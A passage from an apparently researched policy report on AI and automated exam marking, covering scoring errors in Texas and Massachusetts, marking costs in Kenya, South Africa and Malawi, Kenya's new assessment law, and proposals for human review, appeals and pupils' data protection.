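The most detailed record of failures comes from American states that use software to mark essays in their annual tests. Texas began doing so in December 2023. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the state's education agency had trained its scoring program on about 3,000 answers that people had already marked. The program marks every written answer first, and people then re-mark about a quarter of them, including answers it scores with low confidence, answers of a kind it doesn't recognise (such as those with a lot of slang), and a random sample. The agency expected to save more than $15 million a year, mostly by hiring fewer temporary markers.

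School districts soon noticed an unusual number of zeros. In the December 2023 test of second-year high school English, about eight in ten written answers got no marks, compared with about a quarter the previous spring. The agency defended the program, saying that the pupils who sit the test in December are different because many are retaking an exam they failed.

That could well explain much of the rise in zeros. Texas had only introduced the new written questions that year, so earlier Decembers don't offer a fair comparison. Because the question format and the marking method changed so close together, the rise doesn't show whether the program was too harsh. The faster results in Congo don't show what AI contributed, either.

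After the spring 2024 tests, the Dallas school district asked the state to have people re-mark about 4,600 reading tests. By the district's account, roughly 2,000 came back with higher marks. That 43% can't be taken as the grading program's error rate, because a district will naturally choose the tests it expects to go up, and two human markers would also have disagreed on some of them. Still, about 2,000 pupils would have kept their lower marks if nobody had asked for a second reading.

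Texas charges $50 to re-mark a test and waives the fee if the score goes up. A poor family may not want to risk $50 on one test, while a large district can afford to request re-marks for thousands.

### The Massachusetts scoring error

In 2025, Massachusetts's testing contractor, Cognia, used AI to mark essays in the annual state tests and gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of them, NBC10 Boston reported. A teacher in Lowell found the problem that summer when she read her third-graders' essays alongside their preliminary scores and saw that the two didn't match. Her school alerted the state, which asked Cognia to investigate. The company blamed a temporary technical fault and re-marked the affected essays, and the state informed the districts concerned.

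People had been checking about 10% of the machine-marked essays, but it was a teacher who reported the problem. If the checkers chose essays at random, they would have read about 140 of the 1,400 affected essays. That should have been enough to reveal a fault, but those 140 were scattered among tens of thousands of essays that the software had marked normally. A contractor that looked only at average agreement would probably miss them. It would be better for someone to investigate each very large disagreement, even when the average looks fine.

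Researchers also can't anticipate this kind of fault from agreement studies, because those studies test a scoring model under controlled conditions and the fault arose in running it. A model with excellent agreement in March can still give wrong marks in May if a file arrives incomplete or a supplier changes a setting.

### Whether a poorer system would have caught these errors

The Lowell teacher could see both the essay and the mark before the results were final, she had time to read, and her complaint reached people who could act on it. In Dallas, the district had staff who could analyse results and money for re-marks. An exam system with too few teachers may have none of these advantages.

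Congolese candidates have caught some errors themselves. After computerised marking began in 2008, some found their names listed under the wrong school, as Kombo Yetilo describes. Others got a text message saying they had passed, then couldn't find their names on any official list. These mistakes are easy to spot, but a candidate whose answer sheet the scanner misread would only see a lower percentage than she had hoped, and would probably blame herself.

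Appeals are also harder. Kombo Yetilo notes that school heads could take errors to the national inspectorate, but Mobeka Ekabela found no clear way for pupils to challenge the new software's marks in 2025. An appeal is also of limited use to pupils who can't see how the software read their answers.

For a multiple-choice exam, the ministry could catch scanning errors cheaply by letting each candidate see the answers the scanner recorded, along with the key. A million candidates could then check the results without being paid, and would have reason to report at least the errors that lowered their marks. The ministry would also have to write new questions each year.

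Essay marks are harder to check, because a pupil may not know what her essay deserved. A board could start by looking for marks that don't fit the rest of a candidate's results. Suppose 100,000 candidates write an essay, and 1% get a zero for it despite good marks on the other language papers. Reading those 1,000 essays at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks for one examiner. This check would probably catch a fault like the one in Massachusetts if the fault gave good writers zeros, but it would miss a program that was slightly too harsh on everyone from one region.

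## What automated grading costs and how much time it saves

In July 2026, Kenya's Treasury released 1.5 billion shillings (about $11.5 million) to pay teachers who had marked the previous year's national exams. The payment cleared the last of a larger debt, according to The Star's *Relief for 2025 examiners as Treasury releases Sh1.5bn to clear dues* (2026). At the height of the dispute, the Kenya National Examinations Council owed about 45,000 examiners roughly Sh2.7 billion, an average of Sh60,000 ($460) each. Difficulty paying examiners gives a government a reason to consider automated grading.

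But examiners' pay is a fairly small part of what an exam costs. The council needed Sh12.58 billion for its 2025 exams, so the Sh2.7 billion was about a fifth of the total. It also had to pay invigilators, supervisors, drivers and security staff. Halving the marking bill would have cut the total by about a tenth. In *Record KCSE candidature pushes examiner into uncharted territory*, Kihaki reports a shortfall of Sh7.2 billion for 2026. Even free software that did all the marking probably couldn't have closed that gap.

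### What examiners earn

Kenya pays examiners mainly by the script. Arena's *Knec outlines amount teacher examiners will earn for marking KJSEA* lists Sh35 (27 US cents) a script for the 2025 junior school assessment, plus a basic fee of Sh1,500 and Sh250 a day. Machines were to read the multiple-choice sheets, so these fees were for marking written answers. Teachers who trained as examiners that year paid Sh10,500 for the course, equal to the fee for marking 300 scripts.

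Examiners earn more for marking the school-leaving exam, the KCSE. In 2021 the newspaper Nation reported rates per script from Sh50 for a biology paper to Sh77 for English Paper 3, which consists of essays. Each examiner on that English paper had to mark 300 to 650 scripts, for Sh23,100 to Sh50,050. The most expensive scripts to mark are therefore long pieces of writing, which software marks least reliably. According to The Standard, the fee also covers entering scores, cross-checking, settling disputed marks and writing reports, and software would take over only some of that work.

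Nation reports that script fees for the 2020 exam came to about Sh1.03 billion. At Sh50 to Sh77 per script, that would pay for 13 to 21 million scripts.

South Africa recruited 52,000 markers for its 2025 school-leaving exam (Clarke, 2025, *52,000 markers to commence marking of matric scripts on 1 December*). With 903,561 registered candidates (Inside Education, *DBE says 2025 matric exam marking completed across 183 centres*), that is about 17 candidates per marker. Full-scale marking ran from 1 to 12 December (Department of Basic Education, *Basic Education welcomes the successful conclusion of the 2025 marking process*), so faster marking could bring the results forward by less than two weeks. Nigeria may have more time to gain, since Dike (2026, *CB-WASSCE*) reports that its 1,959,636 candidates were due to get their results 45 days after the last paper.

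South Africa is also short of markers in some subjects. SAnews' *Umalusi confirms readiness for final exams* (2026) lists English Home Language, Afrikaans Home Language and History, which all involve a lot of extended writing. The government plans to start marking early and do it in phases. This gives a smaller group of markers time to mark the same scripts without new technology.

### Teachers' marking hours

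Marking takes up teachers' time, and they rarely get extra pay for it. The newest international figures on teachers' hours come from the Teaching and Learning International Survey, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Tushara's *S'pore teachers teach and mark less, but work longer* reports that the average working week in OECD countries was 41 hours. In Singapore it was 47.3 hours, up from 46 in 2018, although teachers there spent less time teaching and marking than before. Other work more than replaced the hours they saved, and the same could happen in a school that buys grading software.

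Figures for marking alone vary a lot. *Overworked, overburdened, and burning out*, published in Pearls and Irritations, reports a survey in which Australian teachers spent 18.1 hours a week on planning, marking and collaborative tasks combined, and half said excessive marking was a significant source of stress. The survey took place just before national tests, which the article says may have inflated these figures. Perš and colleagues cite a survey of 258 American teachers who reported 9.9 hours of marking a week. Its publisher, Learnosity, sells assessment software.

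South Africa and Morocco are the only African countries in the OECD survey, so it provides little evidence about the schools with the worst teacher shortages. A teacher in Malawi with 250 pupils may spend far longer marking than one in Australia, or may have stopped setting written work.

### Who gains from the saving

When a government stops paying teachers to mark, they lose the fee but gain free time, which also has value. The Standard reported that the teachers' union Kuppet wanted marking hours cut from 4am–10pm to 8am–6pm and pay raised to Sh100 a script. But teachers apply for this work and even pay to train for it, so most evidently prefer the fee to the free time.

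The country as a whole gains much less than the government saves, because examiners lose income. Suppose software costs Sh15 a script and replaces an examiner who earns Sh35 a script and values the time it takes her to mark one at Sh20. The government saves Sh20 and the examiner is Sh15 worse off, so the net gain is Sh5. If the software is foreign, most of the Sh15 paid for it also leaves the country.

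Automation would also change who can delay the results. *Kuppet demands better terms for exam teachers* (Lusigi) reports that the union threatened to boycott exam supervision and marking over payments of Sh600. Software would weaken that threat, though not remove it if people still had to review many scripts. It would also make the exam council dependent on a supplier. Kenya's examiners finished marking and then waited months for their money, but a software company could respond to late payment by suspending its service in the middle of the marking season.

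### What automation adds to the bill

A school needs at least one decent phone, a way to charge it and a connection. Some developers promise an app that uses no data. The South African start-up behind The Marking App, for example, plans to use reverse billing, where the app's owner, not the teacher, pays for the data. The company then has to recover that cost from someone. An exam board needs scanners, staff to remove staples and feed in pages, and secure storage for millions of images.

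Someone also has to prepare the mark scheme for the software and test it, which takes about as long for 100 scripts as for 100,000. An exam board has further fixed costs for security, legal work and staff to handle complaints. Some precautions are cheap, such as keeping students' names off their scripts. In the study by Perš and colleagues, Slovenian students wrote a registration number instead, and the university matched numbers to names on its own computers after grading.

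Prices per script are hard to find in the research on grading. Perš and colleagues don't give one, but their design shows that the price depends on the number of model runs and the choice of model. Three separate runs grade each script and a fourth combines the results. They chose three grading runs as a compromise between cost and reliability, and they tested the most expensive model only once because of its cost.

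Model companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, which allows a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose the images of a four-page script, the mark scheme and the instructions come to 10,000 tokens, and the model writes 2,000. At assumed prices of $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, one run costs about 1.1 cents, and four cost between 4 and 5 cents. With a model ten times as expensive, four runs would cost about 44 cents, more than Kenya's Sh35 fee for a junior school script.

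### The cost per script

These costs can be put into a simple formula:

cost per script = F/N + s + m + r × h

Automated grading saves money if its cost per script, F/N + s + m + rh, is less than h, the cost of marking one script by hand. F is the fixed cost, N is the number of scripts, s is the cost of photographing or scanning one script, m is the cost of running the model on one script, and r is the share of scripts that a person reviews.

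The two examples below use assumed figures, which a school or board should replace with its own. The school has 500 pupils in four year groups, and each pupil sits tests in eight subjects three times a year, which produces 12,000 scripts a year. A teacher's time is worth $3 an hour. Marking a script by hand takes five minutes, and photographing it takes one minute. The fixed cost covers an hour to prepare the mark scheme for each of the 96 tests, plus $190 for a phone, power and data.

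In this example, an exam board has a million scripts to mark, about as many as one compulsory paper in Kenya's 2026 school-leaving exam would produce. Under the 2025 junior school rates, an examiner who marked 500 scripts in 14 days would earn about Sh45 (35 US cents) per script. The example adds 15 US cents per script for travel, supervision and premises.

| | School | Exam board |
|---|---|---|
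| Scripts a year | 12,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fixed cost in total | $480 | $100,000 |
| Fixed cost per script | $0.04 | $0.10 |
| Photographing or scanning | $0.05 | $0.08 |
| Model | $0.01 | $0.04 |
| Cost per script before human review | $0.10 | $0.22 |
| Cost of marking a script by hand | $0.25 | $0.50 |

The saving then depends on how many scripts people review:

| Share of scripts reviewed | School's saving in a year | Exam board's saving |
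|---|---|---|
| None | $1,800 | $280,000 |
| 10% | $1,500 | $230,000 |
| 25% | $1,050 | $155,000 |
| 50% | $300 | $30,000 |
| All | Loses $1,200 | Loses $220,000 |

The school breaks even when teachers review 60% of scripts, and the board breaks even when examiners review 56%. The bottom row shows a board that uses software only to check its examiners' work.

Automated grading saves teachers time but doesn't save the school money, because teachers earn the same salary whether or not they mark. The school spends about $310 a year on the phone, power, data and model. If teachers review a quarter of the scripts, they save about 450 of the 1,000 hours they would otherwise spend marking, or roughly 45 minutes a week for each of 15 teachers. That time may be well worth $310, but the school still has to find the money in its budget.

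The cost per script also depends on the number of scripts. If a minority subject has 20,000 scripts and its own fixed costs are only $10,000, they add 50 cents to each script, which is as much as marking it by hand costs.

### How many scripts people would review

In the Slovenian test, about one script in six would have gone to a person. At that rate, the board in the example would save about $195,000. But the class was tiny and the threshold for review was very loose. A script would go to a person only if the three graders' marks were at least 40 points apart out of 100, so marks of 30, 45 and 65 would not have triggered a review. A stricter threshold would send more scripts to people, especially with weaker models.

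A board would want examiners to review scripts close to the pass mark as well as those on which graders disagree. Scripts close to the pass mark made up about a fifth of the total in the earlier example. If graders disagree on these as often as on the rest, examiners would review about a third of all scripts, and the saving would fall to about $110,000.

The formula also assumes that reviewing a script costs the same as marking an ordinary one. Scripts that are hard for the software to mark are likely to be harder for people too. If each takes twice as long to review, a board that reviews a quarter of its scripts saves $30,000 instead of $155,000.

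Appeals could use up much of the remaining savings. A South African government tariff from about 2012 set pay at R64.60, about $8 at the time, for re-marking a three-hour school-leaving paper on appeal. At that rate, 10,000 extra appeals would cost about $80,000. An exam board can pass some of the cost on to families. The Western Cape Government, for example, charges candidates R240 per subject to see their scripts after a re-mark.

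Exchange rates are another risk, because the board would pay examiners in shillings but probably pay for models and foreign software in dollars. Suppose 14 of the 22 cents in the example are dollar costs. If the shilling lost a quarter of its value, a board reviewing 25% of scripts would save Sh14 per script instead of about Sh20. The saving would shrink further if the scanners also needed replacing.

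### Why Texas saves more

Texas's education agency forecast that automated grading would save more than $15 million a year, but an independent audit of the actual savings is hard to find. The forecast also leaves out costs to school districts. About 2,600 of the tests that Dallas sent for re-marking did not receive higher scores. If the state charged its usual $50 for each of these, the district paid about $130,000, on top of its staff's time.

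Even if the forecast was right, Kenya could not expect a similar saving from the same software, because its examiners cost much less. Suppose marking a script by hand costs $3 in Texas and 50 cents in Kenya, and everything else matches the exam board example, including the review of a quarter of scripts. Texas would save about $2.03 per script and Kenya about 16 cents.

The poorest systems therefore stand to save the least money per script, although they have the worst shortages. Their stronger reason to automate is that they can't find enough qualified examiners they can afford. If that is why they automate, they should judge the software by whether it marks accurately and on time, and treat any saving as a bonus.

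### Promised and measured time savings

Some app developers promise to cut marking time by up to 90%. *The Marking App*, an entry in an MIT Solve competition for social ventures, explains how its developers arrived at one such figure. They timed three teachers, who took an average of ten minutes each to mark the same test paper. The developers then used other companies' apps to carry out the three basic steps of their planned app, which took less than a minute. Their product was a prototype with no users, and they had not yet built its marking software.

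The entry doesn't report whether the apps gave the right marks, or any time spent checking them. Timing a single paper may also overstate how long marking takes by hand, because teachers speed up once they know the mark scheme. Even if both timings are right, the saving depends on what the teacher does after scanning. The developers say that a South African teacher sees an average of 300 pupils a day. If all 300 took the test:

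| What the teacher does | Minutes per script | Hours for 300 scripts | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything by hand | 10 | 50 | None |
| Scans and accepts every mark | 1 | 5 | 90% |
| Scans, then checks each script for two minutes | 3 | 15 | 70% |
| Scans, then re-marks a quarter of scripts by hand | 3.5 | 17.5 | 65% |
| Scans, then checks each script for five minutes | 6 | 30 | 40% |

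A teacher would save the full 90% only by never checking the marks. Savings of 40% to 70% would still be very useful, but they depend on scanning going smoothly. If blurred photographs, lost connections and pupils' questions added another two minutes per script, the saving with a two-minute check would fall from 70% to 50%.

The entry's other claim, that teachers would have 90% more time for teaching, does not follow from a 90% cut in marking time. A teacher who teaches for 20 hours a week and marks for six would save 5.4 hours, enough to teach 27% more if she spent all of it in the classroom.

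Measured savings have been much smaller than promised. In the Brazilian trial, the AI-only software made no clear difference to the time teachers spent marking, even though they did not have to photograph anything. The time savings reported in Congo refer to how long candidates waited for results, not how many hours people worked.

Measurements from African classrooms are hard to find. A ministry could collect its own fairly cheaply by choosing 40 schools, giving the software to a random half, and having teachers in all 40 keep a diary for two weeks each term. The diary should record the time teachers spend marking, photographing work, checking grades, handling complaints and working at home, as well as how much written work they set.

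### E-marking as a first step in Malawi

In e-marking, people mark scripts on a screen. It needs no AI, and examiners still judge the answers and earn the fee. In its 2016–2021 strategy, Malawi's exam board planned to adopt e-marking. *Readiness of Human Capital in Implementation of E-Marking of National Examinations* (Kumwenda and Msendema, 2021) describes the problems it was meant to solve. Staff move cartons of scripts from a warehouse to the marking centres, between rooms and back again, and marking can take four weeks. The number of candidates for the primary leaving exam rose from 190,609 in 2010 to 279,084 in 2020.

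The researchers surveyed 541 examiners and watched some of them use a trial version of an e-marking program. More than 96% showed moderate to very high computer skills, including some who had never used a computer before. About two-thirds thought e-marking would be better than marking on paper. Some hoped to avoid dusty scripts that made them cough. Others worried e-marking would be slower or unsuitable for English compositions. One examiner thought computers could do a better job but feared for examiners' jobs.

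The study measured readiness, not cost, so it doesn't show that e-marking is cheaper than paper. It cites a blog post by RM Results, a company that sells e-marking software, as the source for some of the expected benefits.

In the exam board example, marking by hand costs 50 cents a script, including 15 cents for travel, supervision and premises. If e-marking let examiners work from home and eliminated those 15 cents, scanning would use up 8 of them, leaving 7 cents a script, or $70,000 for a million scripts, to pay for the software and computers. In Malawi most examiners would probably still have to travel, because fewer than three million people lived in households with internet access, according to the 2018 census figures cited by Kumwenda and Msendema. Computers for the 1,670 examiners in the groups they sampled from would cost about $500,000 at an assumed $300 each, though the board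 could reuse them for years or borrow school computer rooms.

E-marking can still be worth paying for. Software that adds up and records marks would replace some of the clerical work that Kenyan examiners are paid to do. South Africa's exam bodies have one official enter each mark and a second verify it, SAnews reports, and e-marking could make much of this unnecessary. Senior examiners can also check a colleague's marking the same day without handling the paper scripts.

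A board that has already stored the scans and the examiners' marks could also test a model on 10,000 scripts for about $400 at the price in the example. If the model did badly, the board would have lost little money and would still have a working marking system.

Malawi's main obstacle to automated grading may be money. Thunde, Zuze and Chilunga (2025), in *Developing Sustainable Assessment Systems in Africa*, report that government funding often doesn't cover the exam board's work. They quote the board as saying that it sometimes can't do things properly "because we are restricted by the financial challenges we face". A board in that position would find it hard to buy scanners and computers, even if they saved money within a few years.

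## Rules, consent and decisions by governments and exam boards

Malawi's exam board has to find money for scanners before it needs rules on AI marking, while Kenya's government has started with the law. In 2025 Kenya's education ministry drafted a Bill to replace the Kenya National Examinations Council with a Kenya National Educational Assessments Council, and listed AI among the ways the new council could mark exams. President William Ruto signed a later version into law on 9 December 2026, according to a Capital FM story republished as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

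### What the 2025 draft allowed

Kinyanjui (2025), in *Inside plan to use AI in marking and scoring Kenyan exams*, quotes the clause on marking, under which the council "may, from time to time" use pen-and-paper marking, e-marking, electronic capture of marks, automated marking, scanners that read shaded boxes, AI-based marking, or any other method it thinks appropriate.

The word "may" means that the draft permitted AI marking but did not require it. The last item on the list is so broad that the council could probably have used AI even if the clause had not mentioned it. The draft did require written guidelines for marking, so a candidate who wanted to know whether a person would read her script would have had to look in those guidelines rather than in the law.

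Under the ministry's plan, the council would still appoint chief examiners, team leaders and ordinary examiners, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Govt to End KNEC, Introduces AI for Exam Marking in New Proposal*. Nation.Africa's *CBC* reports that AI would help mainly with multiple-choice and structured questions, and that different assessors would mark different sections of each script. The assessors' separate errors could then partly cancel out.

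AI was a small part of a larger reform. The Bill's main purpose was to fit national assessment to a new curriculum that also judges pupils on projects and practical work. It was one of 11 bills that the ministry prepared after a presidential working party reported in June 2023. Supporters of AI marking argued that it would bring results sooner and reduce human error (Eastleigh Voice, *AI in exam marking?*), but ordinary scanners already do both for multiple-choice papers.

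### What became law

The 2026 Bill had its first reading on 11 August, along with five other education Bills, according to Education News' *Six education Bills could reshape schools, teacher training and tertiary funding*. It became law just under four months later. A September notice republished by allAfrica invited residents of four counties to comment on all six Bills in a single local session of three or three and a half hours, which left about half an hour per Bill. People may have had other chances to comment, but these sessions were very weak evidence that parents had agreed to machine marking.

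It is unclear whether the new law kept the AI marking clause. Education News' *KNEAC Bill proposes major shift in how Kenyan learners are assessed* lists AI marking, but it describes the 2025 draft. Capital FM's account of the new law mentions approved electronic assessment platforms at registered centres, and an August summary on allAfrica mentions electronic assessment methods, but neither mentions AI marking.

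The wording could matter under the Data Protection Act, which EY (2026) names as the most notable of the general laws that have governed AI in Kenya so far. The Act gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. The exceptions include consent and a law that both authorises the decision and provides safeguards. An exam result is clearly a significant decision. If the council ever let software mark a whole exam alone, a bare list of permitted methods might not protect it in court.

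The new law also makes some classroom marking high-stakes, because Kenya will now combine formative assessment with final exams to produce a candidate's score, in a ratio the council chooses. If school-based work counts for 40% and a teacher's app marks it 10 points too low, each of her pupils loses 4 points overall. That is more than the 3-mark error that nearly doubled unfair failures in the earlier pass-mark example. Even if the council approves every program used in its own marking centres, its results could still depend partly on an app it has never tested.

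Kagonye reports in *KNEC to become Kenya National Educational Assessments Council in 2027* that the new council takes over from KNEC in 2027. A lack of money may limit what it can do. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Kenya Overhauls Basic and Higher Education Laws, but Budget Gaps Loom Large* that a 100-billion-shilling deficit threatens all six laws.

### Njoya's objection

Wandia Njoya, a Kenyan scholar and critic of the new curriculum, objected to the 2025 draft on different grounds. "This isn't about tech. It's about business," Eastleigh Voice quoted her as saying. She argued that somebody was getting a contract to mark exams by promising to remove the "pesky teachers" who keep troubling the ministry over pay.

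Eastleigh Voice names no company or contract, so the first half of Njoya's claim remains an allegation. The second half is more plausible. The same article suggests that the reforms could help resolve disputes with teachers' unions over marking fees, which is close to her point but presented as a benefit. The examinations council's later debt of Sh2.7 billion to its examiners gave the government another reason to want fewer of them.

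The motive for automating marking doesn't determine whether the marks are right, but Njoya's suspicion is a good reason to look at who makes the decision. Kenyans.co.ke's list of members for the new council includes the head of the commission that employs teachers and someone from the private sector involved in education management, but nobody from a teachers' union. If the final law kept that membership, the council should at least bar anyone with a stake in a marking company from voting on marking contracts.

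### Exams on screen from 2027

Kenya's plan to move exams onto computers may do more than the law to bring in automated grading. Kihaki (2026), in *Knec to roll out digital exams next year*, reports that the examinations council will pilot electronic assessment in senior schools in 2027, then look for problems before a national rollout. Its chief executive, David Njengere, expects quicker results because computers will mark objective questions and add up the marks.

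The Star's *How paperless national exams will be administered under KNEC's digital shift* (2026) describes a much bolder change, with paperless exams across basic education from 2027 and AI-supported systems replacing much of the manual marking. It notes that the council had not yet issued specific guidelines. Njengere's pilot seems the better guide to what will happen.

The council already runs electronic exams in teacher training colleges. Candidates grew from 45 in 2021 to more than 50,000 in 2026, and examiners no longer have to travel to a residential marking centre. But the school-leaving exam has about 20 times as many candidates. The trainees' laptops must have a 14-inch screen, 8 gigabytes of memory and a battery that lasts three hours. At an assumed $300 each, a million laptops would cost $300 million, roughly three times what the council needed for all its exams in 2025. Four groups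 of candidates could share 250,000 laptops for $75 million, but the council would then need four equally difficult versions of each paper.

Schools would also need a local server, steady power and a backup internet connection. Schools and colleges already report unreliable connections, too little equipment and teachers without technical skills. Mwanaspoti's *Why use of AI in Kenya’s exam marking* describes similar doubts about whether Kenya is ready.

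Typed answers are much easier than handwriting for software to mark, but they may be harder for pupils to produce. A candidate who types 10 words a minute needs half an hour just to enter a 300-word essay, and schools named slow typing as one of the main obstacles. If a board requires typed answers to avoid the software's errors in reading handwriting, marks could instead reflect which pupils have a computer at home. To check for this, the pilot should have some pupils answer comparable questions both on paper and on screen, with examiners marking both.

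### The warning from Arusha

In August 2026 the Association for Educational Assessment in Africa held its annual conference in Arusha, Tanzania, with more than 350 delegates from 28 African countries and elsewhere. The Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen reports that the association warned against letting AI make decisions that could determine pupils' academic futures.

Hussein Mohamed Omar, Tanzania's deputy permanent secretary for education, said in his closing speech that he wanted AI "to strengthen professional judgement, not to hand over that judgement to AI". He warned that without ethical safeguards, AI could compromise the security and credibility of exams and widen educational inequality between African countries. He added that AI can't decide by itself whether a question is valid, culturally appropriate and fair to pupils from different backgrounds, or whether an exam accounts for special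 educational needs.

The last two reasons are about setting exams rather than marking them, so an exam board could accept both and still let software mark a chemistry exam written by people. The worry about inequality applies more directly to marking, since richer countries can afford better models and more checks on them. The Citizen reports no vote or resolution, so the speech is better evidence of the mood among African exam officials than of a binding policy.

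Officials are evidently more relaxed about other uses of AI. The paper's story on the opening day was headlined *Africa deploys AI and data analytics to stop exam malpractice*. But a candidate accused of cheating can lose all her marks, so software that flags cheating needs human judgement at least as much as software that awards marks.

### Two outside models

Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a summary of its working paper, gives the reasons for England's ban on AI as the sole marker of an exam. Pupils work for years on the understanding that trained people will mark their exams, and Ofqual calls this understanding part of a social contract. Pupils have a right to challenge a mark, and nobody can properly review it without reliable evidence of how the marker reached it. Bias could also make the results unfair.

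Ofqual's weakest argument against sole AI marking is that current models lack true understanding. In the Belgian entrance exam, a cheap model came close to the examiners' marks on handwritten mathematics. Ofqual's argument about appeals doesn't depend on what a model understands, and neither does the legal position. Its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, so sole AI marking would remain unlawful in England, however accurate it became, unless Ofqual changed them.

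The European Union's AI Act regulates the software itself. It classes software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, even when teachers use the results only to guide learning. Suppliers must manage risks, test and document the system, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee and override it. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027.

| Use of the software | England | EU, from December 2027 | Kenya's 2025 draft |
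|---|---|---|---|
| Marking ordinary homework | Outside Ofqual's rules | High-risk | Not covered, unless the mark counts towards a national result |
| Checking examiners' marks | Promising | Possibly exempt | Allowed |
| Sole marker in a national exam | Not allowed | Allowed if the system meets the high-risk duties | Not ruled out |

England is therefore stricter than the EU on exams, while the EU is stricter on homework. The possible exemption covers software that detects departures from people's earlier decisions without replacing those decisions. It does not cover software that profiles individuals, and tracking whether one examiner has become harsher might count as profiling.

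The EU's rules could help an African exam board, although they won't protect a pupil in Kenya whose school uses the software. From December 2027, a supplier that also sells in Europe should have test records and technical documents ready, and the board could ask for copies before signing a contract.

### Rules where examiners are scarce

Ofqual's ban does fairly little harm in England, because England has enough examiners. Suppose another country needs 100 physics examiners and can find only 40. If it copies the ban, the 40 must each mark two and a half times as many scripts, or the results come late, or the board recruits people who don't know much physics. Candidates would still have their scripts marked by a person, but a tired or unqualified marker might grade them less accurately than software would.

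The opposing view is that countries with few examiners need the rule more. Doubtful machine marks were exposed in Massachusetts by a teacher who had time to read the scripts, and in Texas by a district that had money for re-marks. Where classes have 80 pupils and candidates never see their scripts, the same errors would probably stand. Many systems also have more examiners than the scarcity argument implies. Kenya had about 45,000 but struggled to pay them, and South Africa recruited 52,000. If a government may drop human marking whenever examiners are hard to find, it has less reason to pay them on time.

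The case for an exemption is persuasive for particular subjects but weak for whole exams. Before using software as the sole marker of a physics paper, a board should publish how many physics examiners it needed, how many applied and what it offered them. The exemption should last one season, so that a temporary shortage doesn't lead to a permanent policy. People should still read the scripts near the pass mark, which even 40 examiners could probably manage.

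### What teachers and pupils have told researchers

Surveys of African teachers or pupils about machine marking are hard to find, and most surveys on AI in African education seem to cover universities. An August article on allAfrica describes a 2025 study of 137 educators at 13 Kenyan universities. The educators saw uses for generative AI in literature searches, summaries, teaching materials and generating ideas, but worried about cheating, data privacy, accuracy and over-reliance. The article doesn't mention marking among the uses, and a sample of about ten lecturers per university can't show what primary teachers with 80 pupils think.

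The survey of 541 Malawian examiners is larger and more relevant, but it covered e-marking, not automated grading, and neither study included pupils.

Kenya's pilot would be a good opportunity to ask pupils about AI marking. Those running it could show pupils their own answer with a machine's mark and an examiner's, without saying which is which, and ask which they think is fairer. They could then ask whether pupils would accept a machine's mark if the results came a month sooner, or if a person would re-mark any script for free. This would be more useful than a general question about whether AI marking is acceptable, which would mostly measure how pupils feel about AI.

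### Permitted uses and local testing

A ministry has to decide what job the software may do, because a general approval of "AI marking" would cover both a homework app and software that is the only marker of a school-leaving exam. Light rules are probably enough for homework, where the teacher can change any mark and the pupil knows that software produced it. Once a mark counts towards a certificate, the ministry should ask for the same evidence whether the pupil wrote the answer in an exam hall or a classroom.

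A board should then test the software on its own pupils' scripts, question by question and in each language of the exam. Ofqual similarly asks for evidence specific to each context, because marking mathematics is so different from marking English.

Grading software can easily pass a small trial by luck. Suppose an exam board tries the software on 200 scripts and finds that four candidates' pass or fail results would change. The sample rate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. In an exam with a million candidates, that range means 5,000 to 50,000 changed results. With 2,000 scripts and the same 2% rate, the range narrows to about 1.4% to 2.7%.

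Two examiners should mark the test scripts separately, so the board can see how often a second person would also have changed the result. The board should decide what error rate it will accept before it sees the figures, because a board that has already paid for the software and announced a date for faster results will be tempted to accept whatever rate it finds. The board should also repeat the test before changing to a new model, and refuse any change during the marking season.

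### Human review that does some work

Governments can promise that a person will review the software's marks, but a tired examiner may approve them without checking. In high-stakes exams, reviewers should therefore give their own mark before they see the software's. This takes longer than approving a mark, so a board that budgets for quick approvals will overestimate its savings.

The board can also test its reviewers by adding some deliberately wrong machine marks to their queue. If they correct 60 out of 100, they will probably miss about 40% of the software's real errors, assuming those are as easy to spot. If 5% of the reviewed scripts had real errors, about 2% of the scripts would still have the wrong mark after review. Senior examiners must remove the planted marks before anyone calculates results.

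### Appeals

Ofqual's concern about appeals suggests that a person who hasn't seen the original mark should mark the script again. An appeal should not consist of studying the reason an LLM gives for a mark, because that reason may not be what produced it. The candidate should be able to see the script, the mark scheme, the marks for each part and any transcript the software worked from. She might notice, for example, that the software read her 208 as 268.

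Appeals usually help only the people who make them. If a fault lowers the marks of 1,000 candidates and 5% of them appeal, the board corrects 50 results and leaves 950 wrong. When software did the marking, the board should therefore respond to a successful appeal by searching for other scripts with the same fault. It has to keep every mark and record which version of the model gave it, because the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time anyone complains.

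The fee for an appeal should at least be refundable, and preferably there should be no fee when no person has checked the mark. Appeals also need to finish before universities and colleges allocate places, because a corrected mark helps a pupil much less once the course they wanted is full.

### Pupils' data

Consent doesn't work very well for a compulsory exam. A candidate who must agree to machine processing or go without a certificate has no real choice, so a board should rely on a clear law that limits what it may do. The limits should cover where images of exam scripts go, who can open them, when the supplier must delete them and whether it may use them to train other products. Removing names helps, but an essay about a difficult time at home can still identify a child.

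Kenya's Data Protection Act generally requires a parent's consent before anyone processes a child's personal data. In a classroom, parents have a real choice because the teacher can mark their children's work by hand. If four parents in a class of 80 refuse, marking their children's four paragraphs takes about eight minutes. The practical risk is often the teacher's own phone, which may hold a year's photographs of pupils' work and automatically copy them to her personal online storage. An app that deletes each photograph from the phone after uploading it would reduce that risk.

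### Dependence on foreign suppliers

If a board relies on one foreign company, the contract should fix the price in local currency for several years, guarantee access to the tested version until appeals are over, and let the board take its scripts and marks to another supplier. An open model run on the board's own computers would be a useful fallback, though the one in the Belgian study was much less reliable on some papers.

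Trained examiners are an even better fallback, but a country can lose them quickly. If there were no scripts to mark for a few years, few Kenyan teachers would pay for examiner training, and the board would have nobody to mark scripts when the software failed. Having examiners mark a random tenth of the scripts each year would keep some of them in practice and provide marks for checking the software.

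An open tender would also partly answer Njoya. Competing companies could mark the same 2,000 scripts without seeing the examiners' marks, and the council could publish the error rates, the prices and who owns the winning company.

### Teaching posts

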